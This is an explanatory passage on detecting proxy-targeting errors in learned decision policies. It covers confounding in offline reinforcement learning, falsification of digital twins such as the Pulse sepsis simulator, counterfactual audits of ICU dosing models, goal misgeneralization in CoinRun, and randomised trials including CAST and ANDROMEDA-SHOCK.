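If a policy fails because it relies on treatments that few patients received, the team can **restrict it to actions that the records support**. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of rare actions, and batch-constrained Q-learning excludes actions that the recorded decision-makers were unlikely to take. Both methods assume that good actions already appear in the records. They reduce extrapolation but not confounding. Doctors both gave and withheld the useless sepsis drug many times, so a learner restricted to supported actions could still draw the wrong conclusion about it.

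**Adding history to the state** helps when past observations and actions contain information that the current measurements lack. Ashton's dog needed only to know whether it had just pressed the button. A sepsis policy might need earlier doses and the trend in blood pressure. This works only if the record reflects the missing information, and it may not reflect a doctor's unspoken impression. Extra history can also make comparable patients rarer, which reduces the effective sample size.

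Sometimes the records contain a confounder that the deployed system may not use, such as a patient's socioeconomic status. Discarding it before training would bias the result. Kim and colleagues keep the variable for training and evaluation but build a policy that doesn't use it. In the importance weights, the old decision-makers' probabilities depend on the full record, while the new policy's depend only on the variables available in deployment. The method assumes that the full record includes every confounder.

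When a confounder is missing altogether, a team can **train the policy for the worst case**. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with the video game Pong. An expert player hits the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. A learner that can't see the opponent concludes that central shots are better than they are. Their method, Causal-DQN, uses the recorded result for the share of cases in which the expert took an action, and assumes the worst possible result for the rest. For a single decision, where p is that share, this gives

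guaranteed value = p × recorded average + (1 − p) × worst possible reward

Li and colleagues report that their method consistently beat standard DQN in twelve Atari games with hidden confounders. The method assumes a limited set of actions and rewards with known bounds.

The treatment with the higher guaranteed survival rate can still be the wrong choice. Suppose the sepsis drug works and prevents a quarter of deaths, but the records omit severity. Half the patients received the drug and 74.5% of them survived, so its guaranteed survival rate is about 37%. Withholding it has a guaranteed rate of 42%, because 84% of the untreated half survived. The cautious learner would therefore withhold the drug, although about 81% of patients would survive if everyone received it, compared with 75% if no one did.

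Other learners **use proxies to correct for the confounder**. For example, if lactate is high in 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, an analyst who finds high lactate in 68% of treated patients can calculate that 80% of the treated patients were severe, because (0.68 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.80. This works only if the rates for severe and mild patients differ, since otherwise the denominator is zero. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) rely on a more general version of this condition, which they call invertibility, and take their proxies from the recorded sequence. They correct the expected rewards this way, but their model of how patients change from one step to the next still averages over the hidden variable as it was distributed in the records.

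*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) **combines several datasets**, using proxies, negative controls and instruments. An instrument is a variable that affects the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. The method works only if the proxies and instruments carry enough information about the hidden variable and the team knows which causal relationships are the same in every dataset. Good instruments are hard to find. Rhee tried using each hospital's rate of prescribing anticoagulants, expecting it to affect patients' recovery only through their treatment. But patients at hospitals with high and low rates differed on 10 of 28 characteristics, so the rate couldn't serve as an instrument.

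After any of these repairs, the team should evaluate the new policy on records that were not used to find the fault or choose the repair. Otherwise, trying enough repairs on the same records will eventually produce a good score by chance.

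## Probing the policy in simulators and with altered inputs

Past records show only the actions that people took. In a simulator, a team can try any action, even a dangerous one, as often as it likes. A digital twin is a simulator meant to predict how a real process responds to chosen actions. But if a twin has causal errors, the results of testing a policy in it will reflect them. For example, if a sepsis twin lowers a virtual patient's risk of death whenever lactate falls, a policy that aims to lower lactate will do well in it. The team therefore needs to test the twin before using it to test the policy.

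### What a correct twin must get right

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, call a twin "interventionally correct" if, for every starting condition and every sequence of actions, its results have the same distribution as the real results would have if somebody imposed those actions on cases with that starting condition. The twin doesn't have to predict what will happen to any one patient, but if 25% of a certain kind of patient would die on a given treatment, 25% of the twin's runs for such patients should end in death.

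Comparing the twin with past records doesn't test this, because the people who took the recorded actions may have chosen them using information the records leave out. Cornish and colleagues give the example of a fleet of cars in which braking hard works well with new brake pads but causes a skid with old ones. The drivers know how old their pads are, and those with old pads avoid braking hard. The records don't include the age of the pads, so hard braking appears to work well for the whole fleet. A twin that models only new pads would match these records, while a twin that models the whole fleet correctly would appear to be wrong.

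The same thing happens with the useless sepsis drug that doctors gave mainly to severe patients. Of the patients who received it, 34% died, but only 25% would die if everyone received it. A twin that predicts 34% matches the death rate among treated patients exactly, while the correct twin, which predicts 25%, seems to be off by nine percentage points.

A more sophisticated comparison can't solve this problem. Cornish and colleagues prove that if some people in the records received anything other than a given sequence of actions, the records alone can't determine what that sequence would do to everyone. The proof keeps every recorded result and changes only the results that the sequence would have had for people who received something else. The original and altered worlds produce identical records, however many are collected, but a twin can match only one of the two worlds. Certifying a twin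 from data therefore requires an extra assumption, usually that the records contain every shared cause of the actions and the results. A randomised trial can guarantee this assumption. It also holds if past observations and actions completely determine what happens next, as they may in some low-level engineering problems.

Cornish and colleagues show that a digital twin can be accurate when it controls every action but wrong when a team starts it partway through a patient's treatment. This can happen because the doctor chose the earlier doses using information that the twin lacks, so patients who received those doses differ from patients to whom a policy would have given them.

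### Refuting a twin with worst-case bounds

Records can sometimes show that a twin is wrong, even when they can't show that it is right. The method builds on bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. The average result if everyone received the action must lie between these bounds, however strong the hidden confounding is. The lower bound uses the recorded results for people who received the action and the lowest possible result for everyone else, as Li and colleagues did to train a policy for the worst case. The upper bound uses the highest possible result instead.

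In the sepsis example, half the patients received the drug and 34% of them died. If all the others would have survived on the drug, the overall death rate with everyone treated would be 0.5 × 34% = 17%. If all of them would have died, it would be 17% + 50% = 67%. The records therefore rule out a twin that predicts 10% deaths when everyone receives the drug, but not one that predicts the true rate of 25% or a badly wrong rate of 60%.

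The range is as wide as the share of patients who didn't receive the action, so it is narrower in groups where most patients did. If the records included severity, an analyst could look at severe patients alone, 80% of whom received the drug, and the range would be 32% to 52%. A twin that predicts 60% deaths in every group would fail this test, although it would pass the overall one. Knowledge from outside the records can also narrow the overall range. If an analyst knows that half the patients were severe and how often doctors treated severe and non-severe patients, and assumes that severity was the only confounder, the range becomes 21% to 59%, which just excludes 60%.

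These bounds are much weaker for checking whether an action changes the outcome at all, which is the question that matters most for proxy-targeting. If nobody received the drug, between 8% and 58% of patients would die. Giving it to everyone could therefore prevent as many as 41 deaths per 100 patients or cause as many as 59. With two possible actions and a yes-or-no outcome such as death, this range is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero, so a twin can have the direction of a drug's effect wrong and still pass.

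Repeated actions complicate the calculation. Suppose an analyst is studying patients whose blood pressure stays low during a four-hour course of treatment. If a doctor departed from that course in the second hour, nobody knows what the patient's pressure would have been in the third hour had the doctor continued it. Cornish and colleagues keep such a patient in the group if the patient's pressure stayed low for as long as the doctor followed the course. They then assume the lowest possible result to get a lower bound and the highest to get an upper bound. They prove that tightening these bounds requires further assumptions.

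A real test must also allow for chance. Cornish and colleagues calculate margins of error for both the bound and the twin's average, and reject the twin only if the gap exceeds both. With 100 patients in the sepsis example, their stricter method would lower the 17% limit to about 3%, so the twin that predicts 10% would pass. With 1,000 patients in the same proportions, the limit would be about 12.7%. If the twin's 10% came from 10,000 runs, its upper margin would be 11.4%, and the test would reject it. (These figures are calculated from their formula for a single test at the 5% level.)

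### Testing a physiology simulator on sepsis patients

Cornish and colleagues applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They compared it with 11,677 sepsis trajectories from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, using hourly measurements from the first four hours of each stay. As in the AI Clinician study, the actions were 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

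They used 583 of the trajectories to choose what to test and kept the other 11,094 for the tests. They chose 721 combinations of a measurement, a group of patients and a sequence of doses. These gave 1,442 hypotheses, because the twin's average could be too low or too high for each combination. Pulse produced 26,115 simulated trajectories for the comparison.

The tests rejected 85 hypotheses. The table shows where these rejections occurred and compares the results with those from Manski's original bounds, which can't use measurements made during treatment.

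| Measurement | Hypotheses tested | Rejected | Rejected with Manski's bounds (of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 94 | 24 | 1 |
| Sodium | 94 | 21 | 9 |
| Potassium | 94 | 13 | 0 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 | 9 |
| Calcium | 88 | 5 | 0 |
| Glucose | 96 | 5 | 1 |
| Arterial carbon dioxide | 70 | 3 | 0 |
| Bicarbonate | 90 | 2 | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 | 0 |

Cornish and colleagues rejected 85 of 1,442 hypotheses, or about 6%. They corrected for the number of tests, so the chance of even one false rejection was at most 5%. Without that correction, a 5% threshold could have produced a similar number of rejections through false alarms alone. Pulse also erred in consistent directions, tending to underestimate chloride and skin temperature and to overestimate sodium and glucose. A less strict way of calculating the margins of error, which is only approximately valid, gave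 281 rejections.

These results show that Pulse is wrong for these patients, but it may still be right about the drugs. The tested version lets a user set a virtual patient's age, sex, weight, heart rate, breathing rate and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. Every other measurement starts at a default value, and 83 of the 85 rejections concern those measurements. A virtual patient who starts with the wrong sodium level may still have the wrong level an hour later, even if the program models the treatment perfectly. Developers would need to find out whether the errors come from the starting values or the modeled drug responses, because better starting values wouldn't correct a wrong drug response.

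The small number of rejections for blood pressure is weak evidence that Pulse simulates it well. In 86% of the recorded patient-hours, the patient received no vasopressor, and no single combination that included one accounted for more than 1.6% of the hours. Few patients received any particular course of vasopressors, so the bounds for most such courses are probably wide. The records therefore provide the weakest test of the twin at the doses that a sepsis policy most needs to get right.

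None of the hypotheses concerned survival either. A twin could reproduce every measurement for four hours and still be wrong about whether raising blood pressure prevents deaths. If a twin passes, the team can conclude only that the records don't contradict it on the comparisons made, for patients like those in the records. Even that conclusion would be weaker if the kind of patients admitted changed.

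Even if a team can't certify a digital twin, it can still learn from it by building several versions that all fit the records but differ on a doubtful arrow in the causal graph. For example, lowering lactate might save lives in one version and make no difference in another. If the policy beats current practice only in the first version, its advantage depends on that untested arrow.

### Breaking a correlation on purpose

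Changing the simulator in this way is one case of a more general test. A proxy and the outcome go together during training, so a policy that pursues the proxy may behave the same as one that pursues the outcome. Testers can tell the two policies apart by building an environment where the proxy and the outcome diverge.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known demonstration. It used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. The agents trained on 100,000 software-generated levels for 200 million steps, so they couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes. The coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end during training, but in the test it could be anywhere the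 character could reach.

The trained agents were still good at avoiding obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They weren't completely indifferent to the coin, because they missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They counted it separately from cases where the agent died or got stuck. Testers of other systems should do the same, because a policy can also fail in an altered environment just because the environment is unfamiliar.

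In the barometer problem, pressing the button never brought sunshine, but here running to the end of the level always brought the coin during training. The agents' mistake therefore lost them no reward until the coin moved, so no training score could have revealed it.

An agent that runs to the right might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end, and watching it run doesn't show which. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through it every time, so it had learned to move right. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. A team that inspected only those estimates would have been wrong about what the agent would do, so teams need to watch the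 agent's actions as well.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more variation helped further. This suggests that a few counterexamples can be enough, but how much variation is needed depends on the task. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region near that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

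Varying the location also doesn't remove correlations that the testers haven't noticed. In another version of the maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line that could appear anywhere. When the testers offered a red line and a yellow gem instead, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It had learned to look for the colour rather than the shape, although its training had favoured neither.

Another game more closely resembles the blood pressure problem. Its agents earned points for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every extra key was useful. When the testers reversed the ratio, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Raising very low blood pressure may save a patient, just as the first few keys open chests. A policy trained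 mainly on such patients could keep raising blood pressure beyond the point where it helps.

Outside video games, testers can use the causal graph to identify which correlations to break. For a lender whose policy can grant payment holidays, they could simulate borrowers who miss fewer payments while on a holiday but are no more likely to repay the loan. They would then count repaid loans and ignore missed payments. If a policy does well in this test, the team may conclude that it didn't depend on that correlation in that simulator. Each suspected proxy needs its own test, and the simulator still has to be realistic about everything the testers left unchanged.

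### Altering what the policy sees

Teams without a useful simulator can still take real records, change one measurement and see how the policy's recommendation changes. Ren and Liao (2026) used this approach in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* to audit two systems that recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors.

MedDT learns by imitation to predict the doctor's next doses from the patient's measurements, the doses already given and the total reward still to come. Ren and Liao's HCT-RL doesn't take earlier doses as input, and it learns partly by imitation and partly by conservative Q-learning. Both were trained on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using up to six four-hour windows at a time.

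MedDT had better standard scores than HCT-RL. Its prediction error was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742, and its estimated value under fitted Q-evaluation was 65.29 ± 1.10, compared with 63.43 ± 0.84. The advantage in estimated value is small, since the margins overlap slightly. Ren and Liao describe both scores as measures of imitation, but only the prediction error is one. Fitted Q-evaluation can favour the wrong policy here because the records are confounded.

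They then ran three audits and, without retraining either model, repeated the noise and context audits on MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same hospital.

| Audit | What Ren and Liao changed | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Added random noise to creatinine | Doses shifted by 0.060 on average (0.062 on MIMIC-IV) | Doses shifted by 0.032 (0.003 on MIMIC-IV) |
| Lactate trend | Set lactate to 15 levels, from low to very high | Treatment fell by about 15%, then partly recovered (rank correlation −0.67) | Treatment rose steadily by about 10% (rank correlation +1.00) |
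| Context | Lowered blood pressure, either alone or with a faster heart rate and rising lactate | Almost the same response in both cases (weaker in the combined case on MIMIC-IV) | Stronger response in the combined case (also on MIMIC-IV) |

The **noise audit** tests whether a policy reacts to a measurement that shouldn't affect the dose. Ren and Liao chose creatinine because they consider it irrelevant to blood pressure and circulation. But creatinine is a sign of kidney function, which doctors may reasonably consider when giving fluids, so some response could be legitimate. A policy that used no patient data would get a perfect score, so a pass shows only that the policy doesn't rely heavily on that one measurement.

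The lactate audit produced the most worrying result. Sepsis treatment guidelines recommend using lactate to guide resuscitation, yet MedDT reduced treatment as lactate rose. The audit combines fluids and vasopressors into a single number, so it doesn't show which of them MedDT reduced. The rank correlation also ignores the size of the change, so a policy that raised its doses by a thousandth at each step would score +1.00. Finally, the audit changes lactate and leaves everything else as recorded, so the altered inputs can describe patients who don't exist, such as one with extremely high lactate and otherwise healthy measurements. Ren and Liao acknowledge this limitation. A pass means that, on average, the policy's total treatment moves in the expected direction when lactate alone changes.

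The **context audit** compares how steeply the vasopressor dose changes as blood pressure falls in the two cases. A policy passes if the slope is steeper when the other signs also worsen. But the formula uses the absolute value of each slope, so a policy that rapidly withdrew the drug from the sickest patients could also pass. Testers should check that the dose rises as blood pressure falls before interpreting the score. A pass then shows that the policy responds to the other danger signs, but not that its doses are right.

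### When doctors stop treating a dying patient

Ren and Liao trace MedDT's behaviour to withdrawal of care. When doctors and families conclude that a patient can't recover, they may stop vasopressors and focus on comfort. Such patients often have very high lactate. The records include the lactate level and the falling dose, but not the reason the dose fell. In one review that Ren and Liao cite, the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal of treatment ranged from 0% to 84% across studies.

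An invented example shows how this could reverse a policy's response. Suppose doctors who are still trying to save a patient give 0.20 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute when lactate is moderate and 0.30 when it is high. They have withdrawn treatment from 5% of the patients with moderate lactate and 50% of those with high lactate. The average dose is then 0.19 at moderate lactate and 0.15 at high lactate. A system that imitates the average will reduce the dose as lactate rises, although the doctors who are trying to save patients increase it.

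Withdrawal of care can also mislead a system that learns from survival, but in the opposite direction. Suppose the drug has no effect and, among patients with high lactate, half of those still receiving it die, while all of those whose treatment has stopped die. The records then show 50% survival with the drug and none without it, so the system will learn to give more. If HCT-RL's reward reflected survival, the confounder that made MedDT fail the lactate audit could have helped HCT-RL pass it.

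The explanation is plausible, but Ren and Liao didn't test it. They say their data preparation follows the AI Clinician study, and according to Cornish and colleagues, that procedure excludes patients whose doctors withdrew treatment. If Ren and Liao kept the exclusion, the clearest cases of withdrawal were already missing from their data, and only cases the procedure missed could have caused the effect. Retraining MedDT without any patients who had moved to comfort care would test the explanation directly. If withdrawal is the cause, the retrained model should respond differently to lactate.

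The two models differ in several ways, so comparing them can't settle the question. Ren and Liao mainly blame MedDT's access to earlier doses, which would fit de Haan and colleagues' finding that imitators can learn to copy the previous action. Removing only the earlier doses from MedDT would show whether this is right. Ren and Liao also credit HCT-RL's weighting of the records with reducing the influence of withdrawal. But the weights favour actions that were rare for similar patients, so they would reduce withdrawal's influence only where it was the usual choice.

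The evidence is limited in other ways too. Ren and Liao audited only two models, and one was their own. They trained each model five times, but the lactate and context results come from the run with the lowest prediction error on validation data, so nobody knows how much those results vary between runs. They didn't repeat the lactate audit on MIMIC-IV.

### Passing the audit while chasing a proxy

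The audits assume the guidelines are correct, so a learned policy could fail because it found a better treatment than they recommend. A failure is therefore a reason to investigate, although few hospitals would want to use a policy like MedDT without a convincing explanation for its failure. Ren and Liao call their audits a necessary safety screen and say a policy that passes still needs testing on patients.

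The lactate audit has a more basic limitation for detecting proxy-targeting errors, because lactate is itself a marker. A policy would pass if it raised the dose because high lactate indicates a severely ill patient who needs more support, but it would also pass if it had learned to lower lactate whether or not the patient benefits. In Ashton's experiment, testers could tell the two dogs apart by showing them a low reading, since one would wait and the other would press a button that only changed the reading. A vasopressor dose is harder to interpret because it may both treat the patient and change the marker.

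A team can test the training procedure, rather than the finished policy, for proxy-targeting errors. It would build a simulator in which a drug lowers lactate but doesn't affect survival, and in which simulated doctors choose doses partly for reasons missing from the records. It would then train a new policy on the simulated records in the usual way. If that policy favours the drug, the team can be sure that the procedure can produce a proxy-targeting error, because the team wrote the simulator's causal graph. If the policy doesn't favour the drug, the procedure avoided the error under that amount of hidden confounding, and the team can increase the confounding until the procedure fails. Only trials of lactate-guided treatment can show whether lowering lactate helps real patients.

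## Testing by intervention, from silent running to staged release

To find out whether an action changes an outcome, someone has to take it in some cases and withhold it in others, choosing the cases at random. Random assignment works because nothing else in the causal graph influences it. In the sepsis example, doctors gave the useless drug to 40 of the 50 severe patients because they could see how ill they were. If someone had instead drawn 50 of the 100 patients by lot, the chance of drawing at least 40 of the severe ones would have been about one in a billion. Random assignment also protects against large imbalances in age, family wishes and any other factor that nobody recorded. Smaller imbalances still occur, and the margin of error allows for them.

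Random assignment protects a comparison only while the groups stay as chance made them. If the sickest people drop out of one group, the groups differ for a reason other than chance. In a drug trial, analysts therefore keep everyone in their assigned group, including people who stopped the drug early or never took it.

A trial can also show effects only on the outcomes it measures. If a perfectly randomised trial of Ashton's button recorded only barometer readings, it would show that pressing the button raises the readings, but not whether it changes the weather.

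### Counting deaths instead of heartbeats

After a heart attack, patients who have frequent extra beats starting in the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, and a large American experiment tested whether this prevented deaths. Enrolment began in June 1987, according to the experiment's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Doctors first gave the drugs openly to find patients who responded, and the researchers then randomised those patients to a drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore already improved the proxy, the frequency of extra beats, in the patients who entered the comparison.

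According to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

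The drugs suppressed irregular beats, yet more of the patients who took them died of irregular heartbeats than of those who did not. Nonfatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in both groups, so a safety monitor who watched only for nonfatal side effects would have seen nothing wrong. Individual doctors also had little chance of noticing, because a doctor with 20 such patients would have expected 1.7 deaths with the drugs and 0.7 without them, and these patients were already considered high-risk.

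The researchers stopped testing encainide and flecainide in April 1989 but continued to test a third drug, moricizine, against placebo. They stopped testing moricizine in August 1991, again because of excess deaths. The 1991 analysis did not explain how the first two drugs caused harm, so a trial can refute a causal belief without showing which causal link was wrong.

### When a surrogate can stand in for the outcome

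A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that takes the place of the outcome in a trial. The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. A confounder or a harmful effect of the treatment that bypasses the surrogate can cause this. It can also happen without either, because patients can differ in ways that averages don't show.

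Suppose a drug brings a marker into the normal range in 70 of 100 patients, but a normal marker raises those patients' risk of death by 10 percentage points. In the other 30, the drug pushes a normal marker out of range, which raises their risk by 30 points. The drug gives a net 40 more patients a normal marker. Setting everyone's marker to normal would save two lives compared with setting everyone's to abnormal (30 × 0.3 − 70 × 0.1 = 2). Yet the drug causes 16 deaths, seven in the larger group and nine in the smaller. Separate experiments would correctly find that the drug improves the marker on average and that a normal marker saves lives on average, but someone who combined these findings would approve a drug that increases deaths.

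Validating a surrogate therefore takes several past trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. The analyst calculates each trial's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, then checks whether one predicts the other. These invented results show a useful marker and a useless one:

| Past trial | Fall in marker | Deaths prevented per 100, marker A | Deaths prevented per 100, marker B |
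|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 30% | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 40% | 4 | −1 |

A new treatment that lowers marker A by 25% should prevent about 2.5 deaths per 100 patients. For marker B, the size of the fall explains only 2% of the variation in deaths prevented. Patients with low levels of marker B might still live longer than other patients in every trial, so a correlation across patients can't validate a surrogate.

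Trials have margins of error, so the analyst also works out how large a change in the surrogate must be before the predicted benefit is reliably above zero. The prediction applies only to treatments that work like those in the past trials, but a learned policy may change the surrogate through a combination of doses that no trial has tested.

### Two trials of what should guide resuscitation

Trials have tested lactate as a guide to treatment. In ANDROMEDA-SHOCK (2019), Hernández and colleagues randomised 424 patients with septic shock to resuscitation guided by lactate or by capillary refill time, the time colour takes to return to a fingertip after it is pressed. Within 28 days, 43.4% of the lactate group and 34.9% of the capillary refill group died. The hazard ratio was 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.02, so chance could explain the difference. By the sample-size formula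 given below, a trial would need about 510 patients per arm to detect a gap of that size reliably, and this one had 212.

The successor, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 (2025), compared a personalised protocol based on capillary refill with usual care in 1,467 patients. The protocol did better on the main outcome, which combined death, time on life-supporting treatment and time in hospital, with a win ratio of 1.16 (1.02 to 1.33). This was because patients spent less time on life support. Mortality was almost the same in both groups, at a little over 26%. Doctors knew which group each patient was in and decided when to end life support, so time on life support depends partly on their judgement. A reward that includes days on vasopressors has the same weakness, since the policy determines when to stop them.

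Neither trial isolates the effect of lactate on survival, because no doctor can set lactate directly. The 2019 trial compared two signals as guides to treatment. Lactate may have done worse because it falls slowly after the circulation recovers, which would lead doctors to keep treating. The lactate group did receive about 400 millilitres more fluid in the first eight hours. The 2019 trial is still useful evidence for a dosing policy, because it tested continuing treatment until lactate improves. It does not support making lactate the target, though it is too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

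### Silent running

A new policy can reach real cases in four steps, each of which changes more of the world than the one before.

| Step | What changes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nothing | Missing data, delays, disagreement with staff |
| Test of one arrow | One action, in a limited number of cases | Whether that action changes the outcome |
| Trial of the whole policy | All the policy's decisions, in one group | Whether the policy beats current practice |
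| Staged release | Decisions for a growing share of cases | Rarer harms, and changes over time |

In silent running, the system makes recommendations from live data, but the staff responsible don't see them. Imperial College London planned this for the AI Clinician, whose claimed advantage over doctors comes from past records. The registry entry for the study, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* (XP1), gives a target of 15 participants at two NHS trusts. The researchers planned to measure the percentage of required data available around the clock, the system's response time and how often it failed.

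Imperial College London's protocol aimed to confirm that the software was robust and reliable in operation. Senior doctors acting as evaluators would say what dose they would give, see the system's dose and then answer again. They would also rate the system's dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". Asking twice is a sensible precaution because it shows how far a recommendation sways a doctor before it can affect a patient. The study would record deaths and organ function too, but these would result from the duty doctors' doses, not the system's.

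A later study, XP2, would put the system on bedside computers in four intensive care units. According to Veeva's copy of the registry entry, XP2 is a feasibility test in preparation for a large randomised trial. The same copy describes XP1 as having tested the system's safety by showing batches of patient data to off-duty doctors. XP1's own entry describes a continuous feed, which is a stronger test of live operation than batches.

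Neither registry entry includes results. Imperial College London's XP1 record dates from October 2023, gives a planned end of August 2024 and now has the status "unknown". AI Analytics's copy of the XP2 entry, last updated on 28 February 2023, the day the study was due to start, also gives the status as "unknown", while Veeva's copy lists the study as not yet enrolling. The public records therefore don't show that XP2 enrolled anyone, and they describe no completed trial of the AI Clinician's effect on patients.

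Good results from silent running wouldn't have settled the matter either. Suppose Ashton's button-pressing dog could only recommend actions, and nobody followed its advice. Every high reading would be genuine, and sun would follow 82% of them, exactly as the dog's learned values imply. The log would seem to confirm the values that make the dog press the button. A reviewer might notice that the dog kept recommending the button, but the log couldn't show what pressing it would do to the weather. Agreement with staff is no better a test, because a policy that copies their mistakes will agree with them.

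Silent running shows how often the policy and the staff disagree, which helps in planning a trial. If they disagree in only half of cases, the average effect of switching to the policy across all cases is half the effect in the cases where they disagree, and detecting it takes about four times as many people. Randomising only the cases where they disagree avoids this increase.

### Testing one arrow, and how many cases it takes

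Before letting a policy make every decision, a team can randomise only the action whose effect it doubts. In the barometer example, someone would flip a coin at each low reading to decide whether to press the button or wait, then record the weather that the next reading is supposed to predict. If pressing worked as the dog's values imply, sun would follow 82% of presses and 50% of waits.

The usual formula for the number of cases in each arm, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

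n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance level with the chance of detection. Rates of 82% and 50% require about 31 trials per arm. In reality, sun follows half the time in both arms. A measured difference near zero would have a margin of about 25 percentage points, which excludes the predicted difference of 32. So 62 randomised trials could reveal an error that DQN still made after 100,000 episodes.

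Medical effects are usually much smaller. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, so distinguishing 18% mortality from 20% takes about 6,000 per arm. Detecting a change in a proxy usually takes far fewer. If a drug reduces the share of patients with low blood pressure from 40% to 30%, about 350 patients per arm are enough to detect it. A team that recruits steadily will therefore know that the proxy has improved long before it can know whether deaths have fallen, and will face pressure to release the policy during that time.

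Rare harms are hard to rule out with a small trial. If no harmful event occurs in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. XP2 planned for 64 participants, some of them doctors, and even 64 patients without a harmful event would leave a rate of nearly 5% possible. A fleet of cars would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that such crashes happen less than once per 100 million miles. Events that also happen without the system, such as deaths in intensive care, need a comparison group instead.

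### Randomising the whole policy

A policy needs its own trial even if every action in it has been tested and passed, because its decisions affect one another. Average effects measured separately also may not combine to predict the policy's overall effect, as the surrogate paradox shows. The main choice in designing the trial is what to randomise.

- **Patients or customers.** This gives the most information per case, but it fails when one person's treatment affects another's. A doctor who sees the policy's doses for some patients may start to copy them for the rest.
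- **Sites.** Whole hospitals or branches use one policy, as in the VASSPR trial of when to start vasopressin. Cases at one site resemble each other, so each adds less information. With m cases per site and a share ρ of the variation in outcomes lying between sites, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 50 patients per hospital and a ρ of 0.02, that factor is 1.98, and the 6,000 patients per arm become about 12,000.
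- **Time periods.** A power plant or a trading desk can switch policies at random from day to day. This suits systems in which everything affects everything else. The periods must be long enough for the last policy's effects to fade, so it can't measure wear that builds up over years.
- **Repeated decisions within a person.** An app can choose a message at random each day for the same user. This quickly shows what a message does over the following hours. It can't show whether the person is healthier a year later, because by then everyone has received every kind of message.

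A trial may also randomise only who receives a recommendation and leave the decision to staff. This measures the effect of offering the policy's advice, so if staff follow it half the time, the measured effect will be roughly half what it would be if they always followed it.

### Learned policies that have been through trials

Most randomised trials of deployed reinforcement learning in health concern messages and coaching, where a bad action does little harm.

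*Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, the protocol for a trial in chronic back pain, describes a system that adjusts the intensity and type of each patient's therapy, using daily step counts as feedback. Piette and colleagues published the results in 2022. They randomised 278 patients to either the system or ten standard telephone sessions. Each week, the system chose a long call, a short call or a recorded message for each patient. At three months, it was no worse than standard therapy on a disability questionnaire. At six months, 37% of its patients had a meaningful improvement, versus 19% of the others, and it used less than half as much therapist time. The researchers measured success by something other than step counts, so the trial is a real test for proxy-targeting. But no group received a random mix of calls and messages, so the trial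 can't show whether learning helped or whether shorter contacts would have been enough.

Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) report the REINFORCE trial in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*. They gave electronic pill bottles to 60 people with diabetes and sent 29 of them daily texts chosen by a learning algorithm. Over six months, average adherence was 74.3% with the texts and 67.7% without, a gap of 6.6 percentage points that is well within chance for groups this small. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the difference was 13.6 points (1.7 to 27.1), so the result depends heavily on the adjustment.

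The control group received no texts, so the result can't separate the value of the algorithm's learning from that of reminders. Data from the bottle cap served as both the algorithm's feedback and the trial's main outcome. The cap records when someone opens the bottle, which usually means they took the pill, but blood sugar would be a better test of whether patients benefited.

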